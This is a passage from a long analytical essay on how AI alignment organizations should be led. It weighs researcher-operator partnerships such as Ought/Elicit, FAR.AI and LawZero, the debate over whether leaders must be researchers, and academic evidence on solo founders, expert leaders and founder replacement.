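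The samples are also small. If a funder scored 40 founders, waited several years and found a correlation of 0.4 between its scores and their results, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.6. At 0.1, using the scores would be little better than choosing at random. Low tens of new organizations start each year and several funders choose among them, so one funder could take many years to reach 40 founders. Funders could reach that number sooner if they scored founders on the same questions and pooled the results, including what became of the people they all turned down.

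## Can a researcher and an operator share the job?

A funder that can't tell whether one person has both abilities could instead look for a researcher who is responsible for the agenda and an operator, a leader whose main work is running the organization. If the pair does the job as well as one person with both abilities, the scarcity of people with both matters much less.

A researcher and an operator can divide only part of the job. Of the six tasks in a founder's first two years, choosing an agenda clearly belongs to the researcher and handling money and law to the operator. The other four, which include hiring and deciding what to stop, require both abilities, so the pair has to do them together and needs a way to settle disagreements.

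### Who decides what?

In a new research institute, a sensible rule is that the founder better placed to spot a mistake makes the decision, and the other has a limited right to object.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the other can do |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Researcher | Ask what each project costs and when it should show results |
| Hiring researchers | Researcher | Check the money and ask former colleagues how the candidate behaves |
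| Pay | Operator, on a scale that both have agreed | Argue that someone belongs on a higher grade |
| Budget | Operator | Refuse a budget that makes the agenda impossible |
| Public statements about research | Researcher | Point out legal problems and warn funders or customers in advance |
| Dismissals | The employee's manager | Hear the reasons first |

Suppose an institute has a $2 million grant and spends $70,000 a month. After six months it has $1.58 million left, enough for about 22 more months. The researcher now wants to hire an excellent colleague at $250,000 a year, which comes to about $25,000 a month with taxes and benefits. Spending would rise to $95,000 a month, and the money would run out in less than 17 months.

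The researcher knows what the new colleague would add, and the operator knows that the hire would make their money run out six months sooner, so neither can weigh the two alone. But if they had agreed beforehand that every hire must leave them with at least 18 months of money, the operator could calculate that they can spend about $88,000 a month. The researcher could then offer a salary of about $178,000, cut about $7,000 a month from something else, such as computing, or ask a funder for more.

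If the researcher thinks this candidate is worth breaking the rule for, somebody needs the final say. If the researcher outranks the operator, the researcher can override the spending limit. If the operator outranks the researcher, someone who can't judge the candidate's work may turn down an exceptional hire. If they are equals, the dispute goes to the board, which may not meet until after the candidate's other offer has expired. Equal partners therefore need to agree in advance who decides what. The operator should probably have the final say on any spending that could leave the institute without money, since running out would end the research too.

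### Pairs that already exist

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun described how they became partners in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Stuhlmüller was a researcher at Stanford who founded Ought, a nonprofit that studied how people could check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Byun had been head of growth at Upstart, a financial technology company. They said a close friend introduced them. Byun had read Stuhlmüller's essays and thought they sounded like her own writing. She wanted a partner with different skills but the same values.

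They then wrote questions for each other in a shared document that grew to around 50 pages, and she showed him all her past performance reviews. Stuhlmüller had started Ought before she arrived, but he told the interviewers it was fair to call her a co-founder because Ought had changed so much since he started it.

One of their disagreements was about GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Byun thought it clearly couldn't do anything useful and nagged Stuhlmüller about wasting his time on a toy. He carried on, and she now says he was right. They told this story together after their company had done well, so they may have made the argument sound friendlier than it was. But the story suggests a healthy arrangement in which she could question the research and he still made the decision.

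Ought listed Stuhlmüller as president and Byun as chief operating officer. Its board included two alignment researchers, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, who could have judged a serious dispute about the research. In 2021 the pair decided to build a product, an AI research assistant called Elicit, which became a separate public benefit corporation in September 2023 with $9 million in seed funding. Elicit's *Our team* now lists Stuhlmüller as chief executive and Byun as chief operating officer. They were still giving interviews together in June 2026, when they appeared on *Radically Better Reasoning*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

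Stuhlmüller and Byun's partnership has lasted about seven years, longer than the alignment research did. In his Foresight Institute profile, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, Stuhlmüller describes Ought's work as exploring approaches to alignment and says that Elicit now focuses on life sciences. Byun told Latent Space that a product has a more direct effect than research, which somebody else has to put into practice. It would be unfair to blame Byun for the change, since Stuhlmüller had tried to start a company before Ought and had long wanted to build tools. He also thinks the approach is much the same as before. But a researcher who wants an institute to keep working on alignment should discuss this early with a potential partner.

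FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, divides research and management more cleanly. Adam Gleave, the chief executive, has a doctorate in AI from Berkeley and used to work at Google DeepMind, according to his staff profile, *Adam Gleave*. His co-founder, Karl Berzins, is president. Berzins's profile, *Karl Berzins*, lists management jobs at an Australian robotics company, a Berlin software company and the conglomerate Swire, and no publications. FAR.AI doesn't explain how they met. In 2023, Hobbhahn named it among the promising new organizations of the previous two years, so the partnership has probably lasted at least three years.

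LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to design safer AI systems, added its operator after it launched. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, was its only president when it announced its launch, and he was still putting together a leadership team. In June 2025, LawZero made Sam Ramadori co-president and executive director (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*). Ramadori had run BrainBox AI, a company that uses AI to make buildings more efficient, and before that had spent 15 years in private equity (Ivey Business School, *Sam Ramadori*).

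When LawZero announced the appointment, it said that Bengio would provide the scientific leadership and Ramadori the operational and strategic expertise. Assigning strategy to one of them is awkward, because choosing what to work on decides much of an institute's strategy. The partnership has survived a big expansion so far, but it is less than a year and a half old. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

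If the two co-presidents disagreed, the board would presumably decide. LawZero (2026) named six directors in January, including Bengio but not Ramadori. The others include a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce, a former judge and the head of Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. They are well qualified to settle an argument about money, but Bengio is the only AI scientist on the board, so the others would probably defer to him about research.

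Two other organizations divided the job differently. Apollo split it among three leaders. Anthropic's co-founders include Dario Amodei, a researcher, and his sister Daniela, who had worked mostly in management. They had known each other all their lives, and an incubator can't create that kind of history between co-founders.

These organizations can be described partly because they all still exist. Two founders who fell out after four months would have left no team page. So these cases show that a researcher and an operator can share the job for years, but not how often it works.

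### When the partners aren't equal

The researcher usually has more power than the titles suggest. Soltys's headline calls LawZero "Yoshua Bengio's", and Hemmadi's does much the same while reporting that someone else will help lead it. If Ramadori left, LawZero would have to find another experienced executive, but losing Bengio would remove the reason people fund it. An operator who knows this may stop objecting to the researcher's decisions, and the researcher then loses the main benefit of having a partner.

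A title, a board seat or a public role can reduce the problem a little. In August 2026 Byun represented Elicit in KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026), a programme about AI and scientific discovery. An operator who can explain the work in public is harder to treat as an assistant. She is also more useful with funders, because she can answer their first few questions about the research without her partner.

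The operator also needs some say in the research agenda, as Apollo's slow interpretability project suggests. An operator who doesn't understand interpretability can still ask what the team expects to have by March, and what it will do if it has nothing by then. An operator restricted to payroll and leases can't ask this. Researchers tend to be attached to their own ideas, so the operator may be the better person to insist on a deadline.

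But giving the operator too much say could also be harmful. Suppose a funder offers $3 million for tests of AI behaviour, while the researcher wants to work on a theory of deception that nobody has offered to fund. The operator knows the tests would pay the staff for three years and may push for them every week. The budget can also change the agenda, even when the agenda is formally the researcher's. If a project needs $1 million of computing and the operator allows $400,000, the researcher will have to do a different project. For this reason, the researcher in the table above can refuse a budget but doesn't write it.

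### Do teams do better than solo founders?

Most investors think so. Howell and Bingham (2019) point out in *Solo vs. Co* that co-founders can write code, pitch to investors, look for customers and comfort each other. Citing the business scholar Noam Wasserman, they add that most venture capitalists are reluctant to fund a company with only one founder.

Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, tested this belief on projects that had raised money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for things in advance. They emailed 65,326 project creators and got full answers from 7,788. Their main analysis covers 3,526 ventures that launched between six months and six years before the survey and had become formal organizations. About 28% had one founder, 31% had two and 41% had three or more. Their coefficients imply the following results for each group, before adjusting for other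 differences.

| State of the venture at the time of the survey | One founder | Two founders | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running as a business | 66% | 47% | 46% |
| Running as a nonprofit or artistic project | 24% | 33% | 36% |
| Not operating | 8% | 18% | 17% |

Solo founders were about half as likely as teams to have stopped operating. The difference remained when Greenberg and Mollick adjusted for the founders' experience, the money raised and the type of product. Solo founders also had higher revenue than pairs, but by less than half a step on a 12-step scale.

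Somers exaggerates the result in *2 founders are not always better than 1*, an article for MIT's business school, by saying that solo founders are "twice as likely to succeed in business". They were about 1.4 times as likely to have a running business (66% against 46% or 47%). The higher figure probably comes from the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which were 2.3 times as high for solo founders as for the largest teams.

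The nonprofit row doesn't show that alignment institutes need teams. Each venture could be in only one row, and a larger share of solo founders were running businesses, so a smaller share could be in the other rows. Perhaps people who want to make money are more likely to start alone. To learn whether solo founders are worse at running nonprofits, Greenberg and Mollick would have needed to know which ventures set out to be nonprofits, then compare survival between those with solo founders and those with teams.

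They say their study is descriptive, because founders choose whether to have a partner. One explanation they offer is that people who succeed alone already have broad enough skills, as Lazear's model would predict. Someone with both research vision and management ability may do very well alone, but that doesn't make founding alone good advice for a brilliant researcher who can't read a budget. Solo founders do worse than teams among companies from the accelerator Y Combinator and in the start-up database Crunchbase, though broad or deep experience closes part of the gap. It makes sense that founders who can do both jobs need a partner least.

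Kickstarter ventures are also very different from research institutes. Nearly half were in artistic fields, and on average only about a quarter of a venture's founders worked on it full time. Friends can abandon a weekend project more easily than leaders can abandon an institute with a grant and a staff.

A solo founder in this study can still have employees, and Greenberg and Mollick suggest that solo founders may be good at delegating to them. One of those employees could be an operator, so a researcher who wants an operator doesn't necessarily have to find one before founding an organization. Stuhlmüller started Ought before Byun joined, and Bengio was LawZero's only president at its launch, so either might have counted as a solo founder at the start.

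Research that doesn't depend on founders' choices would be more convincing. Macro Hive's *Successful Start Ups Build Strong Founding Teams* summarizes an American study of start-ups that lost a member of the founding team to premature death, a loss founders didn't choose. It concludes that strong founding teams help start-ups succeed. But the researchers counted everyone who earned wages in the first year as part of the founding team, which would include a junior programmer who joined in the eighth month. The study therefore supports choosing early staff carefully, but provides little evidence about whether two people should share the lead.

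### How do partners find each other?

Many would-be founders don't know a suitable co-founder. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay *There should be more AI safety orgs*, one reader wrote that he had applied to a few incubators and venture funds without success and thought a co-founder would improve some of his applications. He offered to meet anyone in the San Francisco area for coffee. This may have worked for him, but it is a poor way for a whole field to match co-founders.

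Some online services match founders by skill and personality. Greenberg and Mollick say these services assume that starting with a stranger is better than starting alone, and their results give some reason to doubt it. In their data, pairs were less likely to survive than solo founders and no more likely to survive than larger teams. These results aren't specifically about strangers, though, and some pairs who begin as strangers do well. Byun and Stuhlmüller had never worked together either, but they had a mutual friend, Stuhlmüller's published writing to draw on, and many questions to discuss.

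The trials Hobbhahn wanted funders to pay for would also test partnerships. He suggests that two to five people spend half a year finding out whether they work well together. He thinks training programmes such as MATS are good places to find the other members, and a few groups have started that way. Members of Cadenza Labs, a research group with its own research lead, commented on his essay that they had started during a MATS programme. But a group that forms in a research programme may still lack an operator.

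Incubators can bring in both researchers and operators. Catalyze Impact and Constellation's incubator accept would-be founders who don't yet have an idea, so a good operator can apply without an agenda and look for a researcher there. If one pairing in five would work, a founder who tries one partner has a 20% chance of success, and one who tries three has a 49% chance. An incubator that lets people switch partners in the first few weeks should therefore do much better than one that assigns partners on the first day.

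A few weeks may not be enough to tell whether a researcher and an operator will work well together. People on a short programme mostly see each other being polite and enthusiastic. They are likely to learn whether they agree about the plan, but not how they will behave when funding is late or one of them wants to fire the other's friend. An incubator could reveal some of this earlier by asking each pair to cut an imaginary budget by half and then write down who had the final say.

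The most useful figure would be how many founder pairs who met through an AI safety incubator still work together two years later. Neither Catalyze nor Constellation seems to publish this. They could also ask the pairs who separated what they argued about, which would be more informative than another list of successful founders.

### Are operators easy to find?

Hobbhahn thought in 2023 that a researcher and an operator could share the job. Before he started Apollo, he was very worried that a lack of operations staff would hold it back, but afterwards he wasn't worried at all. He wrote that many good operations people wanted to get into AI safety and that outside organizations could help with the rest. He thought that if earlier groups had struggled to hire, it was largely because they made the work sound unattractive, sometimes describing it as everything nobody else wanted to do. He advised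 founders to advertise publicly, because good operations people don't usually spend their time with researchers.

Three years later, Kairos and Constellation report much worse shortages. The field has grown over that time, and most of the new organizations presumably wanted someone to run them.

But Hobbhahn and the later reports are probably also describing different people. He was writing about staff, and Apollo already had a chief operating officer on its founding team. Once an organization exists, it may be fairly easy to hire someone capable of handling contracts and payroll. Someone who will join before there is a salary, and who can tell a founder that the next hire is a mistake, is much harder to find. Outside help doesn't fill this gap, because a fiscal sponsor pays new employees without judging whether the institute should have hired them.

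The pairs suggest that the two roles separate as an organization grows. Elicit has a head of operations as well as Byun. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists a chief operating officer, a head of finance and a head of business operations in addition to Berzins. LawZero's *Team* lists vice-presidents for talent, legal matters and operations under its two co-presidents. A field could have plenty of people for these jobs and still be short of people like Byun, Berzins and Ramadori.

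Hobbhahn thinks that lots of people would never start an organization but would quickly join one if someone else committed to it. If some of them are experienced managers, a researcher who commits first may find a partner more easily than you would expect from the number of would-be founders.

Some of the best candidates may also be outside the field. Ramadori came from a company that makes buildings more efficient, Berzins from robotics and Byun from finance, and none of them seems to have had a previous job in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation prefer applicants who already know the subject, but a partner who works with an alignment researcher every day can learn it more easily. Bengio is famous and could probably have gotten a meeting with almost any executive in Montreal, but a young researcher with a good agenda and no reputation will need somebody to make introductions.

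## Does an alignment organization have to be led by a researcher?

A researcher and an operator who share an organization may still have to decide which of them leads it. The choice is even less obvious in organizations that train people or campaign instead of doing research. In November 2025, commenters on Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argued about both cases. Kidd's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong. Habryka had also complained about the quality of MATS participants. His opinion of founders could affect who gets money, because he also works on tools for funders and, as Chen mentions in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, plans to build a better platform for AI safety funding.

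### What Habryka and Kidd argued

Habryka wants many more people to found organizations. But he thinks the best ones came from people who wrote a lot and worked out their own view of the problem while running the organization. His argument is roughly this:

1. AI safety organizations mostly have no market to tell them whether their work is useful.
2. Without that feedback, an organization will probably end up doing work that doesn't help much, unless its leader has an independent picture of the problem.
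3. People get such a picture by working on the problem and writing about it publicly, or from long mentorship by someone who does.
4. So the leader of an AI safety organization should have worked on the problem, even if the organization does no research.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Kidd could agree that somebody in the organization has to understand the problem but deny that it has to be the leader. If it's enough for a co-founder or an adviser to understand it, the conclusion doesn't follow.

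Another reader thought AI safety nonprofits do get feedback, but from funders, the big AI companies and the fashions of the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a founder who mainly wants to build something large will tend to follow those influences. The reader contrasted such founders with "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing, can't do it all themselves and so start a team. The reader was most optimistic about people roughly 70% of the way towards the research end of this range.

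Kidd's argument is narrower than Habryka's:

1. Many useful AI safety organizations train people, campaign or sell products instead of doing research.
2. Their founders need to test their ideas on informed people, but can do that without publishing original research.
3. Organizations of this kind have already succeeded.
4. So someone who isn't a researcher can be a good founder in AI safety.

The third premise matters most here, because the two men disagree on what counts as success. When Kidd named seven newer organizations he was excited about, Habryka was much more pessimistic about all of them and offered to bet on how they would look in five years, as judged by a small panel of trusted people.

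### The organizations they named

Habryka thought three organizations had suffered for lack of the right leaders. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, had gone many years without a leader who had research experience. Open Philanthropy's community-building work had, in his view, suffered from a poor understanding of AI strategy. He thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, which made the programme harder to steer. He gave little detail about what a researcher would have done differently, so these examples are mostly his opinion.

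Kidd was unsure about the Centre for Effective Altruism and said he didn't have Habryka's information. He thought Open Philanthropy was a bad example because it had employed good researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, whose work had informed its grants. But Habryka was complaining about one part of Open Philanthropy's work, its community building, and researchers elsewhere in the organization don't help much if the people in charge of that work don't listen to them. If Habryka was right about the community building, Kidd's reply supports his case, because it suggests that employing researchers isn't enough.

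Kidd's own list of 16 successful organizations also gives his argument little support. At least eight of them, including Redwood, Apollo, FAR.AI and LawZero, have or had a researcher at or near the top. The clearest exceptions are organizations such as MATS and BlueDot Impact, which mainly train people. According to BlueDot Impact, Kidd left research because he decided he could do more good by building infrastructure than by publishing papers.

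The two men hardly disagree about research institutes. Kidd told one reader that strong researchers should found research start-ups, and another that even large research nonprofits, such as RAND, tend to have leaders with research experience. A founder of Redwood said it makes sense for him to spend a lot of his time thinking about the research, because Redwood's main product is research and it depends on hiring talented people. He admitted that he was keener on new intellectual work than was best for Redwood.

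An experienced interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS was happy for people without AI safety expertise to found organizations with a partner who has it. But he struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked whether Apollo had had one, the only person anyone suggested was its chief operating officer, and another reader replied that he didn't seem to have worked in AI safety before. Apollo may therefore be an exception to the pattern the mentor described, but it still fits the rule that researchers should lead research institutes, since Hobbhahn, who led it, was a researcher.

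### Doing research, judging it and choosing judges

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three abilities as one.

| Ability | What the leader can do | How a funder could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing research | Produce results that other researchers use | Read the papers |
| Judging research | Tell which projects matter, and which are going wrong, before the results are in | Ask for written opinions on current projects and compare them with what happens |
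| Choosing judges | Find people with good judgement and act on unwelcome advice | Ask whom the leader consults and when they last changed a decision |

Someone can be good at research without knowing which research matters. Habryka says this of most of the MATS mentors whose research he admires. So appointing a good researcher as leader would not reliably give an organization the judgement he thinks it needs. He thinks people acquire and demonstrate that judgement by doing research and writing about it. He may overrate such writing because he runs a forum for it, but public writing does let strangers check someone's reasoning before there are any results.

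Kidd's position is easier to defend if a leader can rely on other people's judgement, as he did at MATS. The organization had stopped working with two mentors whom one reader considered among the few people working on the real problems in alignment. Kidd thought both did important research and said the decision had been tough. He said MATS had relied partly on feedback from past participants and partly on a selection committee that included experts in the mentors' field. The reader replied that it is easy to avoid responsibility by deferring to committees, and that Kidd ought to set research priorities better than the field as a whole does. Yet the reader also called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered. Hardly anyone in the exchange doubted that Kidd could manage, and they argued about whether he was managing people towards the right work.

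A committee can judge better than any of its members, but only if they make different mistakes. Say a leader who can't judge research asks three advisers whether to back a project, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If they all learned the subject from the same people and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser. Alignment is a small field in which many of the experts know each other, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

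The leader also has to recognize good advisers. One reader found good strategic judgement fuzzy and asked Habryka how anybody can identify it. Reputation is the obvious guide, but a leader who relies on it will have the problem Habryka worried about if reputation mostly follows what funders and AI companies like. Choosing good advisers matters much more for an institute that stakes $5 million on one theory than for a training programme with a hundred mentors and a range of approaches, where one bad choice does limited damage.

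### Do expert leaders run better organizations?

The management scholar Amanda Goodall has studied this question in universities and hospitals. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), she followed 55 British universities through national research assessments in 1992, 1996 and 2001. She counted how often other scholars had cited each of 157 university heads, and adjusted the counts for discipline because a highly cited molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a highly cited social scientist. She then compared the heads' scores with the number of departments at their universities that later received the top grades.

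The heads of the ten universities that gained the most top-rated departments from 1992 to 2001 had an average score of 9.6, compared with 3.1 for the heads of the ten that gained the fewest. Universities whose heads scored ten points higher in the early 1990s tended to gain about 2.4 more top-rated departments over the nine years. The link was also clear from 1992 to 1996, but not from 1996 to 2001.

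Goodall tested whether successful universities simply attract famous scholars, and found that a university's results in 1992 did not predict how highly cited its head was in 2001. But a university might have hired a distinguished scholar as part of an existing plan to improve its research, and the plan could have caused the improvement. She also had no measure of management ability, so the highly cited heads may have been better managers too.

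Goodall interviewed 26 British and American university heads about why scholars might make better leaders. They said that academics trust a leader who has done the work, that scholars understand what a university is for, that a leader can more easily enforce a standard they have met themselves, and that appointing a scholar tells staff and donors that research matters. University heads probably overrate their own contribution, but all four reasons could apply to an alignment institute, and the first would help with hiring, which Apollo found hard.

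The heads had received about 95% of their citations before they took the job, so whatever they contributed wasn't mainly research they did while in charge. Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015) found similar results in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, a study of 169 people who had chaired economics departments at 58 American universities. Chairing a department, which involves managing its daily business and hiring its staff, is closer to running a small institute than heading a university is. Departments tended to improve more in how much they later published in leading journals when their chairs had more citations to their best papers. An increase of one standard deviation in citations, starting from none, was associated with an improvement of about half a standard deviation. Neither the number of papers the chair had written nor the papers they published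 as chair made a detectable difference.

The three economists urge extreme caution about cause and effect. One reason is that they counted citations as of 2012. For someone who became chair in 1998, that includes 14 years of citations after the appointment, some of which the department's growing reputation may have helped to attract. They also cite a study of 112 British universities in which better-managed departments did better research and teaching. A good scholar who manages badly may therefore not be a good choice for chair.

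The hospital evidence is weaker. Goodall's *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* traced the careers of the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties in 2009. In cancer, 51 of the 100 were doctors, with 33 running hospitals in the top half of the list and 18 in the bottom half, according to VoxEU's *Should physicians manage hospitals*. Doctors ran 34 of the 100 hospitals for digestive disorders and 37 for heart disease. In HealthManagement (2011), Goodall put the quality scores of hospitals run by doctors about 25% above the average.

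These figures cover a single year, so the best hospitals may just have been better at recruiting doctors as chief executives. Goodall points out that nobody can assign chief executives to hospitals at random. The hospitals were all among the best in the country, so the figures don't show how a doctor would affect a struggling one. And 17 of the top 50 cancer hospitals had a chief executive who was not a doctor, so people without medical training can run excellent hospitals.

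University heads and hospital chief executives usually take over organizations that already have finance departments and experienced deputies. Goodall's studies are therefore some evidence that an alignment institute with 50 staff should have a leader who has done good research, but they are little evidence about who could build one from nothing. Young companies are a closer comparison for founding, because both scientists and professional managers run them.

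### Does a founder need an agenda at the start?

Hobbhahn thinks a new group can start with other people's research, and says other organizations usually have projects they would like to hand over.

A reader who commented on plans for the incubator Catalyze Impact thought it was a good idea but disagreed with Hobbhahn. The reader thought that expecting a new organization to have a detailed plan within a few months was one of the most harmful things in the field. Hobbhahn's alternative removes that pressure but still doesn't include time to understand the problem more deeply and look for new approaches. In principle, a group could begin with familiar work and change direction later, but the reader thought this was uncommon unless the founders had planned it from the beginning.

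An invented example shows why money matters. A group that extends other people's work produces one unit of useful results every six months, or four in two years. If it spends the first six months exploring, it has a 10% chance of finding an approach that yields ten units every six months, and otherwise it goes back to ordinary work. With two years of funding, exploring yields 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 units on average, and it is the better choice as long as the chance of finding such an approach is above about 4%.

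With six months of funding, the explorers have a 90% chance of no results when they ask for more money, so most sensible founders would choose the ordinary work. The reader therefore thought two years of guaranteed funding was a more realistic minimum. If funders don't want to commit to an untested organization for that long, they could give it a short grant and promise its members longer support. Project Tailwind's pre-seed grants usually last less than two years, so they may be too short for this kind of exploration.

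Exploring does little good if the people doing it have poor judgement, but it may also be how they develop good judgement. One MATS mentor recalled a 2017 internship in which he basically sat and thought about AI safety for three months. The internship produced only a few blog posts but helped him think more deeply afterwards. For a recent MATS group, he chose people who seemed happy to do the same.

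Copying other people's work isn't a safe choice either. The interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS thought most attempts to found interpretability organizations looked doomed, even though they could follow an existing agenda. Kidd replied that a healthy field has many small start-ups that fail. Another reader thought the point of founding an organization is to work on a problem everyone else is neglecting, and saw little value in a fifth company that tests AI models or a fourth interpretability lab. Hobbhahn's advice might still suit a group that mainly needs to learn to work together, but Apollo's survival isn't evidence for it, since Apollo had its own agenda when it launched.

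## In biotech and deep tech, do scientists or professional managers run companies better?

Deep tech companies sell products based on new science or engineering that may take years to develop. Like biotech companies, they often start with a scientist's idea, and somebody then has to build an organization around it, as in alignment. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University who has published research on using a camera to warn drivers of collisions, co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Intel bought the company for $15.3 billion in 2017.

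In these companies, investors often decide whether a founder stays in charge. VCs usually want board seats in return for their money, and the board chooses the chief executive. Once outsiders hold most of the seats, they can replace the founder with a professional manager. Boards do this so often that economists can study nearly 2,000 replaced founders. Alignment institutes have probably changed leaders too few times for statistical analysis.

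### Founders who succeed also lose the job

Boards replace successful founders as well as failing ones. In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, Wasserman (2003) found that, at 202 internet start-ups, a founder's chance of losing the chief executive's job rose when the company finished developing its product, and again with each round of money from outside investors. In STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), a clip from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, he points out that founders celebrate both milestones.

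His explanation is that the job changes once the product is finished. Until then, the chief executive mostly leads a technical team, and the person who had the idea is often the best one to do it. Afterwards the company needs marketing and sales, which the founder may have no experience of. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, adds that a new chief executive may do things that a founder could do but won't, such as dropping the original strategy or changing the early staff.

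His example is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. Within about two years, Cirne had a team of fifty and two large investments from VCs, who held three of the five board seats. When Wily needed more money, the board decided the company also needed someone with stronger business skills and gave Cirne's job to Richard Williams. Cirne kept a narrow technical role. Wily sold for $375 million in 2006, and Cirne admits he could never have achieved that himself. But he regretted the early decisions that led to his replacement, and at his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

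Wasserman also surveyed 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups between 2005 and 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if the founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats. Each point was associated with a 17–22% lower valuation (the share price in the latest investment round times the number of shares). At 20% a point, a company that would be worth $10 million with neither kind of founder control would be worth $8 million with one and $6.4 million with both. The link was strongest in companies at least three years old.

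But a low valuation could also be why a founder still has control. If no investor is interested in a company, nobody asks for a board seat. Wasserman partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself in different years, but a change in a company's prospects could still both attract investors and raise its valuation.

Boards in technical companies seem somewhat more willing to keep founders. *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering*, a study of several industries, found that founders were more likely to remain chief executive where the top managers had more specialized technical knowledge. Nearly all the senior staff at an alignment institute have that kind of knowledge, so its board might be slow to replace a founder even if it had the same powers as a VC.

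### Why a simple comparison gives the wrong answer

Comparing companies run by founders with those run by hired managers can mislead, because boards don't replace founders at random. The table below uses invented data for 200 companies, half of them in trouble. In this example, replacing the founder raises every company's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

| State of the company | Successes when the founder stayed | Successes when the board replaced the founder |
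|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Doing well | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All companies | 50 of 140 (36%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

Hired managers mostly took over companies that were already in trouble, so the bottom row alone doesn't show that they make companies worse. This selection problem affects every simple comparison between founders and their successors.

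Researchers can't fully adjust for whether a company is in trouble, which would solve the problem in the table, because the board knows things that never reach their data, such as that the best scientist is about to leave. Selection can also work in both directions at once. Chen and Thompson (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and argued that replacement should be most common among the worst and the best companies, because in both cases the founder's ability doesn't match the quality of the business. Companies that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. This fits their argument, though it doesn't show how any of the companies would have done under its founder.

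### Evidence from changes in the law

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) avoids much of the selection problem. It covers 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which had replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, start-ups that had replaced a founder were less likely to go public or be sold on attractive terms.

They then used changes in state law that made founders easier or harder to replace for reasons unrelated to how a company was doing. Many American employees sign non-compete agreements, which restrict them from leaving to work for a competitor. Fourteen states changed how strictly these agreements apply, some making the rules stricter and others relaxing them. Where the rules are strict, a board has more trouble hiring an experienced executive from another company in the industry, so it is more likely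 to keep the founder. A state doesn't change its law because one start-up is in trouble, so the change works a little like a coin toss that makes replacement easier for some companies than for others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 start-ups are in states that relaxed their rules and 1,000 similar ones are in states that did not. In the first group, boards replace 200 founders and 120 companies succeed. In the second, boards replace 150 founders and 110 companies succeed. The relaxed rules led to 50 more replacements and 10 more successes, so each extra replacement raised a company's chance of success by 20 percentage points on average (10 ÷ 50). Boards replaced many of the other 150 founders because their companies were failing, but this doesn't distort the estimate because it is true of both groups.

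When Ewens and Marx did this calculation, the result reversed, and replacing a founder made a good sale or listing more likely. In one version, from their *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"*, companies that had replaced a founder were 6 percentage points behind in the plain comparison and 42 points ahead in the calculation based on the law. The second figure is very imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 73 points. A gain of 42 points is also hard to believe in such a risky business, since Ewens and Marx cite earlier research on more than 22,000 venture-backed start-ups in which 75% ended up worth nothing. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

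Ewens and Marx also assume that the laws affected companies only by making founders easier or harder to replace. But relaxed rules also let a start-up hire engineers from its competitors, which could help it whoever was in charge. They checked whether the legal changes affected the number of sales and listings in a state, and found no clear effect. But their estimate for stricter rules was compatible with anything from about 31% fewer to 27% more, so they could have missed a moderate direct effect.

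The result also covers only companies whose boards would replace the founder if a good executive were available and otherwise would not. We can learn little from it about founders whom no sensible board would want to lose. So Ewens and Marx have good evidence that boards with doubts about a founder often benefit from replacing the founder, but much weaker evidence that professional managers are better in general.

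Almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at their companies in another role, close to the share that the economists Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri found among Silicon Valley start-ups in 2002. Hellmann and Puri saw hiring outside managers as one way VCs make young companies more professional, often after the companies have begun to succeed. Among the approximately 1,300 replaced founders whose career histories are in the appendix, about half of those with a doctorate stayed, compared with 37% of the others. This fits the idea that a scientist can hand over the company and go back to research.

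But replacement seemed to help more when the founder left altogether. Founders who stay may make it harder for their successors to change anything, or they may stay at companies with fewer problems to fix. Either way, a board that hopes to keep its founder as head of research can expect some friction.

### Do academic founders do worse?

A professor who starts a company might be good at science but bad at the rest of the job. Roche, Conti and Rothaermel (2020), in *Different founders, different venture outcomes*, tested this with 1,723 American biotech and medical device start-ups founded between 2005 and 2012. They classed a start-up as academic if at least one founder was a professor or student when it began, and 39% met that definition.

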